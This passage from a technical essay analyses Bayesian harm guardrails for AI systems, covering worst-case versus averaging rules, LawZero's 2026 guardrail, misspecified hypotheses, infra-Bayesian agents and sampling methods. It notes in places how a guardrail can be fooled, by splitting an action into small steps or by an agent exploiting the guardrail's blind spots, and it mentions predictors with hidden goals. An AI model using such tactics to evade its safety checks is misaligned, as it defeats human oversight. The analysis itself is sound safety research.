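For the higher dose with $k$ = 5, this is about 0.278, the same as for an action with a harm probability of 0.0205 under every hypothesis. The rule now amounts to ordinary averaging with a stricter limit, since an estimate of 0.05 corresponds to an average harm probability of only 0.0019. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (Hashidate, 2026) proves that the two kinds of doubt reduce to one like this only if their penalties are equal. A builder who wants disagreement between hypotheses to count for more than a known risk must therefore penalize changes to predictions more than changes to weights.

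The rules differ most clearly when the higher dose stands next to an action with a known risk of the same average size:

| Rule | Higher dose | Harm probability of 0.0205 under every hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.0205 | 0.0205 |
| Exponential average, $k$ = 5 | 0.205 | 0.0205 |
| Common penalty on weights and predictions, $k$ = 5 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 0.372 | 0.0205 |
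| Worst case over all three | 0.90 | 0.0205 |

An agent could lower the exponential average's estimate of harm by splitting an action into smaller steps. Suppose it divides the higher dose into ten steps, each with a tenth of the harm probability under every hypothesis. At $k$ = 5, each step gets an estimate of about 0.0025, so the ten add up to 0.025, compared with 0.205 for the undivided dose. Hansen and Miao found the same effect when they divided time into shorter and shorter intervals while keeping the penalty fixed, which made the extra caution disappear. Their remedy is to reduce the penalty in proportion to the size of the step. Here this means using $k$ = 50 for steps a tenth as large, and the estimates then add up to 0.205 again. This remedy requires knowing how finely the agent has divided its plan. The mean of the worst 5% doesn't have this problem, since each step with a tenth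 of the harm probability gets a tenth of the estimate.

### When refusing does harm

All these rules compare one estimate with a fixed limit and treat refusal as the safe choice. In the exploding bandit, if the guardrail rejected every arm, the episode ended and the agent lost future rewards, but this didn't count as a death. A water works can't stop operating whenever it is unsure, and if it needs the higher dose to kill a dangerous bacterium, refusing that dose may make people ill.

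Suppose that without the dose, the harm probability is 0.06 under all three hypotheses. Giving the dose is safer on average, with a harm probability of 0.0205. The worst case is 0.90 with the dose and 0.06 without it, so a guardrail that compared worst cases would refuse. If it also applied the limit of 0.05 to refusal, neither option would be acceptable.

Far-fetched hypotheses can also predict disaster from refusing. The previous section described a copy of hypothesis 1 that predicts disaster after the first delivery from a new supplier. Someone could just as easily write a copy that predicts disaster if the works turns the delivery down. If both copies have the same weight and the same harm probability, they cancel when the guardrail compares averages. Under the worst-case rule, they make both options look terrible. This is a strong reason to prefer averaging, or something close to it,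 wherever doing nothing carries real risks. The dangers don't cancel if one side's is more plausible, as with hypothesis 3.

Hansen and Sargent warn in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* that considering only best guesses can mean ignoring serious dangers, while considering only bad outcomes can lead to extreme policies that do poorly in more normal conditions. They also reject the idea that admitting uncertainty should by itself make policymakers passive.

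### LawZero's 2026 guardrail

LawZero's newer design compares releasing an answer with withholding it, using a predictor that approximates the posterior average. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the predictor averages across them and doesn't seek an experiment to decide between them. At the water works, someone else would have to order the laboratory tests.

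In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define the guardrail's test precisely. The designers choose a harmful event $H$. Let $Q$ be the predictor, $c$ the context (such as the question and earlier questions), and $q$ the answer that the system might release. The guardrail withholds the answer if

$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{withhold}) \ge \text{log-odds limit}$$

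where logit $p$ is the log-odds of $p$. The predictor treats releasing and withholding as interventions, so it estimates what each choice would cause. A forecast can also change the outcome it describes, as when a warning about a bank makes its customers withdraw their money. The system therefore looks for a value of $q$ that is still accurate after its release.

Suppose the answer is a recommendation for the higher dose, which has an average harm probability of 0.0205 if the works follows it. The verdict now depends on what would happen without the recommendation. With a log-odds limit of 1, which allows the odds of harm to rise by a factor of up to about 2.7, the results are:

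| Harm probability if the guardrail withholds the answer | Change in log-odds from releasing it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | +5.34 | Withhold |
| 0.01 | +0.73 | Release |
| 0.03 | −0.39 | Release |

In the last row, releasing the answer makes harm less likely. A guardrail that checked only the probability of harm after release, with a limit of 0.01, would still have blocked the answer.

The design no longer assumes that refusal is harmless, but it still assumes that withholding is the conservative option. The 2026 paper states this assumption and leaves open what limit is suitable when withholding is itself risky. If the guardrail checks actions as well as answers, it also needs a cautious default action for comparison. That default may be hard to choose when the system is already in the middle of an operation, because stopping could be the most dangerous option.

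A limit on the change in log-odds can also block a small increase in the probability of harm while allowing a much larger one. Raising the probability from 0.0001 to 0.0003 increases the log-odds by about 1.1, so a limit of 1 blocks it. Raising it from 0.30 to 0.50 increases the log-odds by only about 0.85, so the same limit allows it, although the increase in probability is a thousand times as large. The paper replaces probabilities very close to 0 or 1 with fixed values to avoid infinite log-odds. This also makes the guardrail ignore changes between extremely small probabilities, but it doesn't stop the guardrail from allowing large increases at higher probabilities. A builder could add an ordinary limit on the probability of harm to block actions that are likely to cause it.

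### What LawZero's safety argument covers

The worst-case theorem bounds the true probability of harm from each accepted action, as long as the true hypothesis has enough prior weight. The 2026 argument is instead about whether training could produce a predictor that misjudges harm in a coordinated way, as a system with hidden goals might.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a chosen amount over the whole period of use, compared with never answering at all. This amount is separate from the log-odds limit for a single answer. They sort possible predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. Their main theorem is

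$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictor's settings are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase the fraction in a band. If these were 10⁻¹² and 1,000, the bound would be one in a billion.

The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm would require many errors that all fit together. In one of the paper's examples, harming 100 users of a mental-health chatbot might require its guardrail to miss 100 critical messages for each user. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only a fraction of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. This number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. According to the paper, $C_{\text{bad}}$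 should be small because training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. In practice, though, nobody can calculate either quantity directly. A search that found many dangerous predictors in a band could refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but no search could prove the claim by failing to find any.

The theorem measures danger by the posterior, not by the truth. At the water works, a predictor that matched the posterior would assign the higher dose a harm probability of 0.0205 even if hypothesis 3 were true. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, so their argument doesn't address the main objection to averaging, which is that it can dilute a true warning. They also exclude deliberate misuse, adversarial questions, manipulated priors or datasets, and the interaction of several predictors. LawZero's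 *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, adds that the argument doesn't by itself show that larger agents built on the predictor are safe.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of $H$ by 0.1 and the effects accumulate, the total increase is 10, which takes a harm probability from one in a million to about 2%. A log-odds limit of 0.2 would allow each of these answers. The paper therefore needs a separate assumption that even the ideal predictor stays within the total risk allowed for the whole period. One way to satisfy it would be a risk budget that each answer uses up, but this requires knowing how the risks of separate answers combine.

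A builder who worries about dilution could still use LawZero's predictor with a more cautious rule. The predictor accepts conditional questions, so the guardrail could query it for the probability of hypothesis 3 and for the probability that the dose causes harm if hypothesis 3 is true. With the same two numbers for the other hypotheses, the guardrail could calculate the mean of the worst 5% or the exponential average. But a person or another part of the system would first have to propose hypothesis 3.

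## When none of the hypotheses is true

The worst-case guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be on the guardrail's list with a prior above zero. At a real waterworks, this is close to impossible because one hypothesis would have to be right about every valve and sensor. So the builder needs to know what happens when every hypothesis is wrong about something.

### The weight goes to the closest hypothesis

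The weights still add up to 1 when the truth is missing, so false hypotheses must share them. Which ones gain depends on their relative entropy from the truth:

$$D(p\,\|\,h) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{h(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the true probability of an observation $x$, and $h(x)$ is its probability under the hypothesis. The sum is the average amount per observation by which the hypothesis's log-likelihood falls short of the true distribution's. If one hypothesis has a slightly smaller shortfall than another, its likelihood relative to the other grows exponentially as independent observations come in.

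Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up inside a particular set of one or more hypotheses. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) describes this set as the hypotheses with the least relative entropy. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a similar result for models with infinitely many unknowns. Bengio and colleagues note that their convergence theorem for independent data can be adapted by replacing the true hypothesis with the closest ones.

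But these results measure closeness on the incoming data, which may have little to do with harm. Suppose the water works logs whether a pump alarm goes off each day, and the true rate is 30%. Hypotheses 1 and 2 put it at 28%, and hypothesis 3 at 35%. Hypothesis 3 is right about the toxic product and wrong only about the alarm rate. Its relative entropy is about 0.0056 per day, compared with 0.0010 for the other two. After about 1,000 days, its weight typically falls below 0.0002, the cutoff that would have kept it in the set with 99% probability had it been entirely true. After 2,000 days, its weight is about two in a million. With hypothesis 3 excluded because of its error about pump alarms, the guardrail accepts the higher dose.

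The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the data come from one of the hypotheses. The builder could add a fourth hypothesis that combines the toxic product with an alarm rate of 30%, but covering every combination of 50 such details with ten possible values each would take 10⁵⁰ hypotheses.

When a system's actions affect its data, they can also affect which hypothesis is closest to the truth. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that the posterior then concentrates on the models closest to the truth when each action is weighted by how often the learner has taken it. A guardrail that rejects every high dose therefore favors whichever hypothesis best describes ordinary doses.

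### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle on either. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses with any prior weight are that it favors heads and that it favors tails by the same amount. Each has a prior weight of one half.

Suppose the probability of heads is 0.6 under the first hypothesis and 0.4 under the second. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If $k$ is the number of heads minus the number of tails, the odds are $1.5^k$. Once $k$ reaches 12, the posterior probability that the coin favors heads exceeds 99%.

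Since the coin is fair, $k$ is equally likely to go up or down at each flip. After 10,000 flips it is typically about 100 away from zero, which gives odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1 in favor of a false hypothesis. But $k$ follows a random walk that always returns to zero and crosses to the other side. With probability 1, the posterior gets arbitrarily close to certainty in each hypothesis infinitely many times. The average time until the walk returns to zero is infinite, so the periods of false certainty can be extremely long.

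Suppose the two hypotheses disagree about whether an action is harmful. With α = 0.01, both are in the plausible set only while $k$ is between −11 and 11. After 10,000 flips, the chance that both are in the set is about 9%. Lowering α to one in a million raises that chance only to about 27%. Otherwise, only one is in the set, and the guardrail's verdict depends on which way the walk has drifted.

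Even the best available hypothesis can predict badly. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes an agent that assumes a coin has some fixed bias and considers every bias equally likely. If the flips strictly alternate, the agent's forecast approaches one half, which is a reasonable approximation. But if the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the agent ends each block giving a probability of about two-thirds to that block's outcome. The next block is twice as long and contains only the other outcome. If tails meant an accident, the agent would consider an accident least likely just before a long run of them.

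### Can anyone check the list?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* makes a circularity objection. To know that the guarantee applies, someone has to verify that the list of hypotheses includes one that describes the world adequately where harm is concerned. When a system is used in open-ended settings, this may be as hard as the safety problem the guarantee was meant to solve.

Gelb gives reasons to expect the list to be inadequate. An agent can't specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself, and the real world contains the agent and much else. The same limit applies to a guardrail, whose world includes the AI system it checks. If that system is more capable than the guardrail, no hypothesis the guardrail can run will predict it exactly.

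A commenter on Gelb's post objects that complex hypotheses can still be easy to tell apart. Suppose a hidden rule gives each network of points and lines a number, which is either the size of the largest group of points all connected to each other or the size of the largest group with no connections at all. Both are very hard to compute in general. But in a network where every point is connected to every other, the first number is the total number of points and the second is 1, so asking for the number of one such network reveals the rule. Another commenter replies that such cases are contrived, and that a list of hypotheses that people can write down and a learner can use is unlikely to include an exact description of the universe. A guardrail also has to calculate harm probabilities from the hypothesis it identifies, so telling hypotheses apart isn't enough.

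The objection is weaker for narrow uses. Chemists might be able to check that a list covers every known by-product of a disinfectant, and a single check would serve for the thousands of proposals the guardrail has to judge. Nobody knows how to do a similar check for a general-purpose AI agent. One of the co-authors, introducing Bengio and colleagues' paper on a forum, agreed that the hard part is obtaining the Bayesian system the paper assumes, and described the aim as a safety case that includes proofs, which is less than a formal proof of safety.

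### Broader lists and partial hypotheses

One response is to make the list of hypotheses enormous. In his essay, Bengio proposes representing hypotheses as computer programs of any size, so that the list includes a correct explanation, or at least the best one that a human could conceive. The truth is then much less likely to be missing, but α is extremely small. A real guardrail also has limited time and memory, so it can't run every program, and the truth may be missing from the ones it can run.

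Bengio also suggests taking theories from the scientific literature. These would have fairly high priors, because a reference to a published paper is a short description. Picking one paper out of 100 million takes about 27 bits, which gives a prior of roughly 7 × 10⁻⁹. If the system could read and translate all such theories, it would miss only those that humans also miss. This would help at the water works if a chemist had already published on the toxic product, but not with a new catalyst that no human understands.

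Published theories are rarely complete. A theory of disinfectant chemistry, for example, doesn't predict pump alarms. Bengio and colleagues therefore list partial hypotheses as an open problem. They compare these hypotheses to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, and hope for bounds that don't require any single model to be right about everything.

This already works in a simple case, where every hypothesis predicts the laboratory tests, given whatever else has happened, and the guardrail updates its weights only on those tests. The pump alarms then have no effect. The earlier proof still applies to any hypothesis that gives the right probabilities for the tests, and the proof's harm bound holds if the hypothesis is also right about harm. But if one hypothesis predicts test results and another predicts customer complaints, Bayes' rule can't compare them without further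 assumptions.

### Surrounding each hypothesis with a ball

The first repair keeps the original hypotheses but allows for errors in each. Distributionally robust optimization looks for decisions that do well under every distribution within a given distance of an estimated one. A guardrail can do the same by replacing the harm probability $r$ under a hypothesis with the highest $q$ for which

$$q\ln\frac{q}{r} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-r} \le \rho$$

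The left-hand side is the relative entropy between an event with probability $q$ and one with probability $r$, and ρ is the radius of the ball. For the higher dose, the adjusted harm probabilities are:

| Radius ρ | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.027 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.11 | 0.999 |

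If only hypotheses 1 and 2 are in the plausible set, the guardrail accepts the dose with a radius of 0.01 and rejects it with a radius of 0.1. If the direction of the divergence is reversed by swapping $q$ and $r$ in the formula, a radius of 0.01 raises 0.001 to about 0.0135 instead of 0.008.

A builder could justify a radius by estimating how large an error could have gone unnoticed in the data. If the truth is at distance ρ from the hypothesis, $n$ independent observations favor the truth by a factor of about $e^{n\rho}$. If the builder considers a factor of 20 enough to expose an error, then errors up to about ln(20)/300 ≈ 0.01 could have gone unnoticed in 300 comparable observations, so 0.01 is a sensible radius.

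For catastrophes, the radius has to be much smaller. A ball of radius 0.01 raises a harm probability of one in a million to about 1,600 in a million. If the harm limit is one in a million and a hypothesis puts the risk at one in ten million, the guardrail can accept the action only if the radius is at most 0.0000014. By the same reasoning, justifying a radius that small would take about two million observations.

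The works has no comparable observations at the higher dose, so a radius estimated from ordinary doses may be far too small there. If hypothesis 3 is true but missing from the list, the ball around hypothesis 1 would need a radius of about 5.9 to include hypothesis 3's harm probability of 0.90. A guardrail with that radius would reject almost everything.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, make a related criticism of robust reinforcement learning. Much of that work trains an agent in a simulation and assumes that reality lies in a ball around that simulation, which must therefore be accurate enough. They add that realistic approximations often break down outside particular regions.

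A ball around the harm probability doesn't keep a hypothesis in the plausible set either. If a hypothesis is at distance 0.01 from the truth on each observation, the odds in favor of a better-fitting hypothesis can grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, over 1,000 observations.

### Discarding hypotheses more slowly

The second repair reduces the effect of each observation. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

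$$P_\eta(h_i \mid D) = \frac{P(h_i)\,P(D \mid h_i)^{\eta}}{\sum_j P(h_j)\,P(D \mid h_j)^{\eta}}$$

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the weights never change. In the pump example, η = 0.4 leaves hypothesis 3 with a weight of about 0.0005 after 2,000 days, still above the cutoff of 0.0002. But the weight falls below the cutoff after about 2,500 days, so tempering only delays the problem. Tempering doesn't stop the swings in the coin example either, though it raises the excess of heads needed for 99% certainty from 12 to 29.

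*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows why tempering can still be useful. In its simplest experiment, a fair coin flip determines how each data point is generated. On heads, the horizontal position is random and the height is zero plus noise, and on tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The candidate models are polynomial curves of degree up to 50, and all assume the same amount of noise everywhere. This assumption is false, but the closest model still has the right curve, a flat line at zero.

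With 100 data points, ordinary Bayesian inference fitted a wiggly curve and predicted badly. It performed very well on the same data without the points at (0, 0), even though those points lie exactly on the correct line. In related experiments with no limit on the number of terms, the posterior moved to more and more complex models as the data grew. So the posterior can fail to find the closest hypothesis even in a fairly simple problem, although it is usually expected to find it. The theorems that support this expectation need stronger conditions when the model is wrong than when it is correct.

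Their SafeBayes method chooses η from the data. For each of several values, it goes through the observations in order. At each observation, it calculates the expected log-loss of a model drawn at random from the tempered posterior based on the earlier observations. Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. SafeBayes picks the η with the smallest total. In the polynomial example, it chose about 0.4 and predicted well. The more obvious method of scoring the averaged prediction tends to choose an η close to 1, which doesn't help, because an average of many bad models can score well even when each model is far from the truth.

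If the truth is on the guardrail's list, the guarantee still holds for any fixed η between 0 and 1. The likelihood ratio of a rival to the truth averages at most 1, and raising it to a power between 0 and 1 keeps the average at most 1. The reciprocal of the truth's weight therefore still can't rise on average. This argument doesn't cover an η that changes with the data. Tempering also makes the guardrail more cautious, because alarming but false hypotheses last longer. With η = 0.4, discarding one takes 2.5 times as much evidence.

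### Hypotheses that are sets

Infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's research programme, changes the definition of a hypothesis. In Appel and Kosoy's version, a hypothesis assigns each action a credal set, which is a set of possible outcome distributions. The hypothesis is true if the real distribution always lies inside the set for the action taken, even if that distribution changes over time, depends on the past, or is chosen by an opponent. Several hypotheses can be true at once.

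This gives partial hypotheses a precise form. A chemist could claim that the higher dose forms a toxic product at least half the time and allow any rate of pump alarms, so no sequence of alarms would count against the claim. For the fair coin, a set containing every chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 would be a true hypothesis. Unlike a ball, such a set can fix the probability of one event exactly and leave the probability of another unconstrained. Appel and Kosoy's example is a household robot that can describe its own movements with fairly exact probabilities but needs a set of distributions for people's behavior.

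Gelb uses a betting game to show what can go wrong with a single distribution. The game has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and a predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. Bob, a Bayesian, wins $1.10 for a correct answer and loses $1 for a wrong one, so he expects to gain five cents and bets. But Omega foresees his answers and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right on both, a one-in-four chance, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents per round. Ingrid, who uses infra-Bayesianism, allows for every way in which Omega might choose. Every bet then has a negative worst case, so she declines. An AI agent that knows its guardrail's blind spots and chooses what to propose would be in a similar position to Omega.

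An infra-Bayesian learner is designed to earn nearly the best reward that a true hypothesis guarantees. Appel and Kosoy prove, for two families of problems, that its total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows no faster than roughly the square root of $T$, so with 100 times as many rounds, the bound on the average shortfall per round is about a tenth as large. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give an efficient algorithm with such a bound for one linear case, but show that several small generalizations are NP-hard. Their learner can ignore possibilities that never occur, so it doesn't have to identify the whole true hypothesis.

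These bounds are less useful for preventing catastrophes, because a guardrail needs to avoid the first fatal mistake. The bounds limit the total loss over many rounds with bounded rewards, which allows the learner to make mistakes along the way.

The approach also weakens the realizability assumption without removing it, since the truth still has to lie inside one of the sets. A set of every possible distribution always contains the truth, but it guarantees nothing, and a worst-case guardrail that included it would reject every action. So the builder still has to decide how much each hypothesis should leave unspecified.

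### The 2026 experiments

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind for small problems. The agent stores a finite list of ways to evaluate each policy and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value. When an observation rules out some possible futures, it keeps a record of their value so that its later decisions stay consistent with its earlier plans. With only one item on the list, the agent's results exactly matched an ordinary Bayesian agent's in four test problems.

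In another test, the agent repeatedly chose between two arms. The chance of a reward could change at every step, but it stayed between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. In the worst case it loses 0.3 per step compared with the better arm, while an agent that always chooses the first arm can lose 0.5. The comparison with Bayesian agents is rather weak, because those in the test were certain of one pair of probabilities. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

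The agent also handled a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take an open box containing $1. Taking only the closed box is better when the predictor is more than 55% accurate, and the agent chose correctly both above and below that threshold. It knew all the rules and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

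The most relevant test for a guardrail is the trap bandit. One arm pays 1 with a probability of 0.7 and the other with a probability of 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The reported losses fit a chance of 0.01 per pull and runs of 100 steps. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to the world being risky and planned for the worse case. The Bayesian agents below always chose the arm with the higher expected reward:

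| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for the actual world. Each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled it once before avoiding it. The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior kept pulling it, because a 1% chance of being in a risky world lowered the arm's expected reward only from 0.7 to about 0.6. A version of the Bayesian agent that explored by sampling hypotheses from its posterior did little better, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5%.

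When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. That level of regret corresponds to choosing the worse arm in 99 of 100 steps.

The trap bandit includes both the safe and the risky world among the Bayesian agent's hypotheses, so it doesn't test what happens when none of them is true. The agent failed because its prior was wrong. The worst-case rule with both worlds in the plausible set would also have avoided the trap. A more direct test would use a trap that changes over time in a way none of the agent's hypotheses describes.

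## Computing the worst plausible case

The worst plausible case is easy to find with three hypotheses and exact weights, but a real guardrail might have more hypotheses than a computer could ever list. Before each action, it has to estimate the posterior weights, decide which hypotheses pass the cutoff, and find the one among them that predicts the most harm. New observations usually arrive between actions, so the weights and the plausible set keep changing. An averaging guardrail such as LawZero's predictor only needs to estimate one average, so it doesn't have to apply a cutoff or search for the most harmful hypothesis.

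### From weights to a plausible set

The product of a hypothesis's prior and likelihood, $u_i$, is often easy to calculate. The hypothesis's posterior weight is $u_i/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of these products over all hypotheses. Common sampling methods avoid calculating $Z$ by comparing two hypotheses at a time, since the ratio of their weights is $u_i/u_j$.

The relative cutoff can't avoid such a sum, because it compares each hypothesis's weight with the total weight of all hypotheses ranked at least as high. The guardrail could draw hypotheses at random and count how many rank that high, but this gives the total only as a share of $Z$. A fixed floor of α gives the same guarantee without any ranking, but it still requires $Z$.

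Small errors also matter much more for the plausible set than for the posterior. Suppose hypothesis 3 had a weight of 10⁻⁸ and an approximation left it out. This would change average harm probabilities by at most about one in a hundred million, so the approximation would look excellent. But if the cutoff is low enough to include hypothesis 3, leaving it out would lower the worst case for the higher dose from 0.90 to 0.02. This helps explain why Bengio and colleagues expect the plausible set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior.

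### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest method is to draw hypotheses from the posterior and keep a list of the ones that appear. The chance that a hypothesis of weight $w$ doesn't appear in $n$ independent draws is $(1-w)^n$, or about $e^{-wn}$. To get this down to 1%, the guardrail needs about $\ln(100)/w \approx 4.6/w$ draws:

| Weight of the hypothesis | Draws for a 99% chance of seeing it |
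|---|---|
| 0.02 | 230 |
| 0.0002 | 23,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 460 million |

The last two weights are the proof's limits on α when the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.02 and one in a million, respectively. At a thousand draws per second, 460 million draws take more than five days. The guardrail could reuse the draws for many proposals, but only until new data change the weights.

The draws have to include every hypothesis, because nobody knows which one is true or which predicts the most harm. If 100 million hypotheses each had a weight of 10⁻⁸, it would take about 2.3 billion draws to see all of them with 99% probability.

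### Searching for harm directly

Bengio suggests drawing hypotheses from a different distribution, namely their probabilities given that the action causes harm. By Bayes' rule, the chance of drawing hypothesis $i$ is then

$$\frac{w_i\,r_i}{\bar r}$$

where $r_i$ is its harm probability and $\bar r$ is the average over all hypotheses. For the higher dose, hypothesis 3 has a chance of 0.018 / 0.0205, or about 88%, on every draw. Three draws are enough to find it with 99% probability, compared with about 230 under plain sampling.

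The search becomes faster by a factor of $r_i/\bar r$. Suppose an alarming hypothesis has a weight of 10⁻⁸ and a harm probability of 0.90. Finding that hypothesis takes about ten million draws if the average harm probability is 0.0205, but about 510 if the average is one in a million. The method therefore works best when almost all the weight is on hypotheses that predict no harm, which is also when a guardrail is most likely to accept the action by mistake.

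Bengio and colleagues also suggest sampling at a low or gradually falling temperature, a technique long used in optimization. At temperature $T$, each probability $p$ becomes proportional to $p^{1/T}$. A low temperature concentrates the search on the most probable hypotheses. Annealing starts with a high temperature, which makes the probabilities more equal so that the search tries a wider range of hypotheses, and then lowers it step by step.

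Lowering the temperature can lead the search away from the worst plausible case. For the second action in the comparison of selection rules, weight times harm was 0.036 for hypothesis 1 and 0.018 for hypothesis 3. Hypothesis 3's share of draws falls from 32% at a temperature of 1 to 20% at 0.5 and 0.1% at 0.1. The search therefore ends at hypothesis 1, which gives a harm probability of 0.04, even though hypothesis 3 gives 0.90. To find the worst plausible case, the search would have to maximize the harm probability alone among hypotheses that pass the cutoff, which would require testing the cutoff repeatedly.

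Raising the temperature has a different drawback, because it makes implausible hypotheses more likely too. Suppose one hypothesis has nearly all the weight and another has 10⁻⁸. At a temperature of 2, the chance of drawing the second rises to about 1 in 10,000. But if there are also 100 million hypotheses with weights of 10⁻¹⁰ each, they account for almost all the draws, and the chance of drawing the second is only about 1 in 10 million.

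### Training a network to search

A long search before every action would make the agent very slow. Amortized inference does most of the computation in advance by training a neural network that can then produce hypotheses or probabilities quickly.

One widely studied type is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet. It builds an object in small steps, such as a causal diagram one arrow at a time. Training aims to make the probability of each finished object $x$ proportional to a given score $R(x)$. If the score is prior times likelihood, the network samples from the posterior. A common training condition, called trajectory balance, is

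$$Z \cdot P_F(\tau) = R(x) \cdot P_B(\tau \mid x)$$

Here $P_F(\tau)$ is the probability that the network follows the path $\tau$, which ends at $x$, and $P_B(\tau \mid x)$ is the probability assigned to that path given that the result was $x$. Summing both sides over all paths to $x$ gives $Z \cdot P(x) = R(x)$, because the $P_B$ values sum to 1. The network also learns $Z$, which would equal the sum needed for the cutoff test if training were perfect.

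In practice, the network trains on paths that it samples. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) explains that the network rarely samples regions it gives negligible probability, so it learns little about them even if their scores are high. Adding random steps helps in small spaces, but there are about 10¹³ chains of ten amino acids, so purely random steps would almost never produce a particular one.

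Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Avoid What You Know*, train a second network to look for high-scoring objects that the first one neglects. In an experiment with short chains of amino acids, an object counted as neglected if the first network gave it less than a fifth of the correct weight. Compared with earlier methods, this one found roughly ten times as many different chains with a high predicted chance of killing microbes. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) lists other remedies, including reusing earlier finds in training and searching for improvements near them.

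Another approach divides the space into regions and samples each one separately. da Silva, Souza and Lahlou (2026), in *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets*, tried this on a line of 256 positions with one peak near each end. An ordinary GFlowNet needed more than three times as many training steps to fit the target about as well. They also proved that, for an arbitrary region, deciding whether a half-built object can still end up inside it is NP-complete, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. The check is easy if the regions depend on a simple count, such as the number of arrows in a diagram. A guardrail would need to sample the region of hypotheses that pass the cutoff and put harm above C, and no simple count defines that region.

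These experiments provide little evidence about hypotheses with very low weights, because they measure how quickly a network finds high-scoring objects and how far its distribution is from the target. Leaving out a hypothesis with a weight of 10⁻⁸ changes that distance by only about 10⁻⁸. Using weight times harm as the score would favor hypotheses that predict more harm, but the network would then have to learn a different distribution for every action.

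### Missing, spurious and misweighted hypotheses

Bengio divides the errors of such a network into three kinds. It can miss a hypothesis that has a high posterior probability, give too much weight to a spurious one, or find the right hypotheses but get their weights slightly wrong.

Slightly wrong weights are the easiest to deal with. The builder can estimate the size of these errors during training and leave a margin. For example, if the network never underestimates a weight by more than a factor of ten, lowering a fixed floor by the same factor restores the guarantee, though the plausible set may then be much larger.

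The network samples spurious hypotheses, so the guardrail can calculate prior times likelihood for each one and detect that it doesn't fit the data. *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* (2025) shows a typical case. A network trained to reproduce a distribution with separate peaks left thin bridges of probability between them, where there should have been almost none. The bridges had little effect on the overall error, but under the worst-case rule, a single alarming hypothesis on a bridge could block an action if it passed the cutoff.

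Bengio worries less about spurious hypotheses than about missing ones, but a spurious hypothesis can take weight from the correct one. If the network gives half the total weight to a spurious hypothesis, the weight of hypothesis 3 falls from 0.02 to 0.01. With α = 0.015, hypothesis 3 then drops out of the plausible set.

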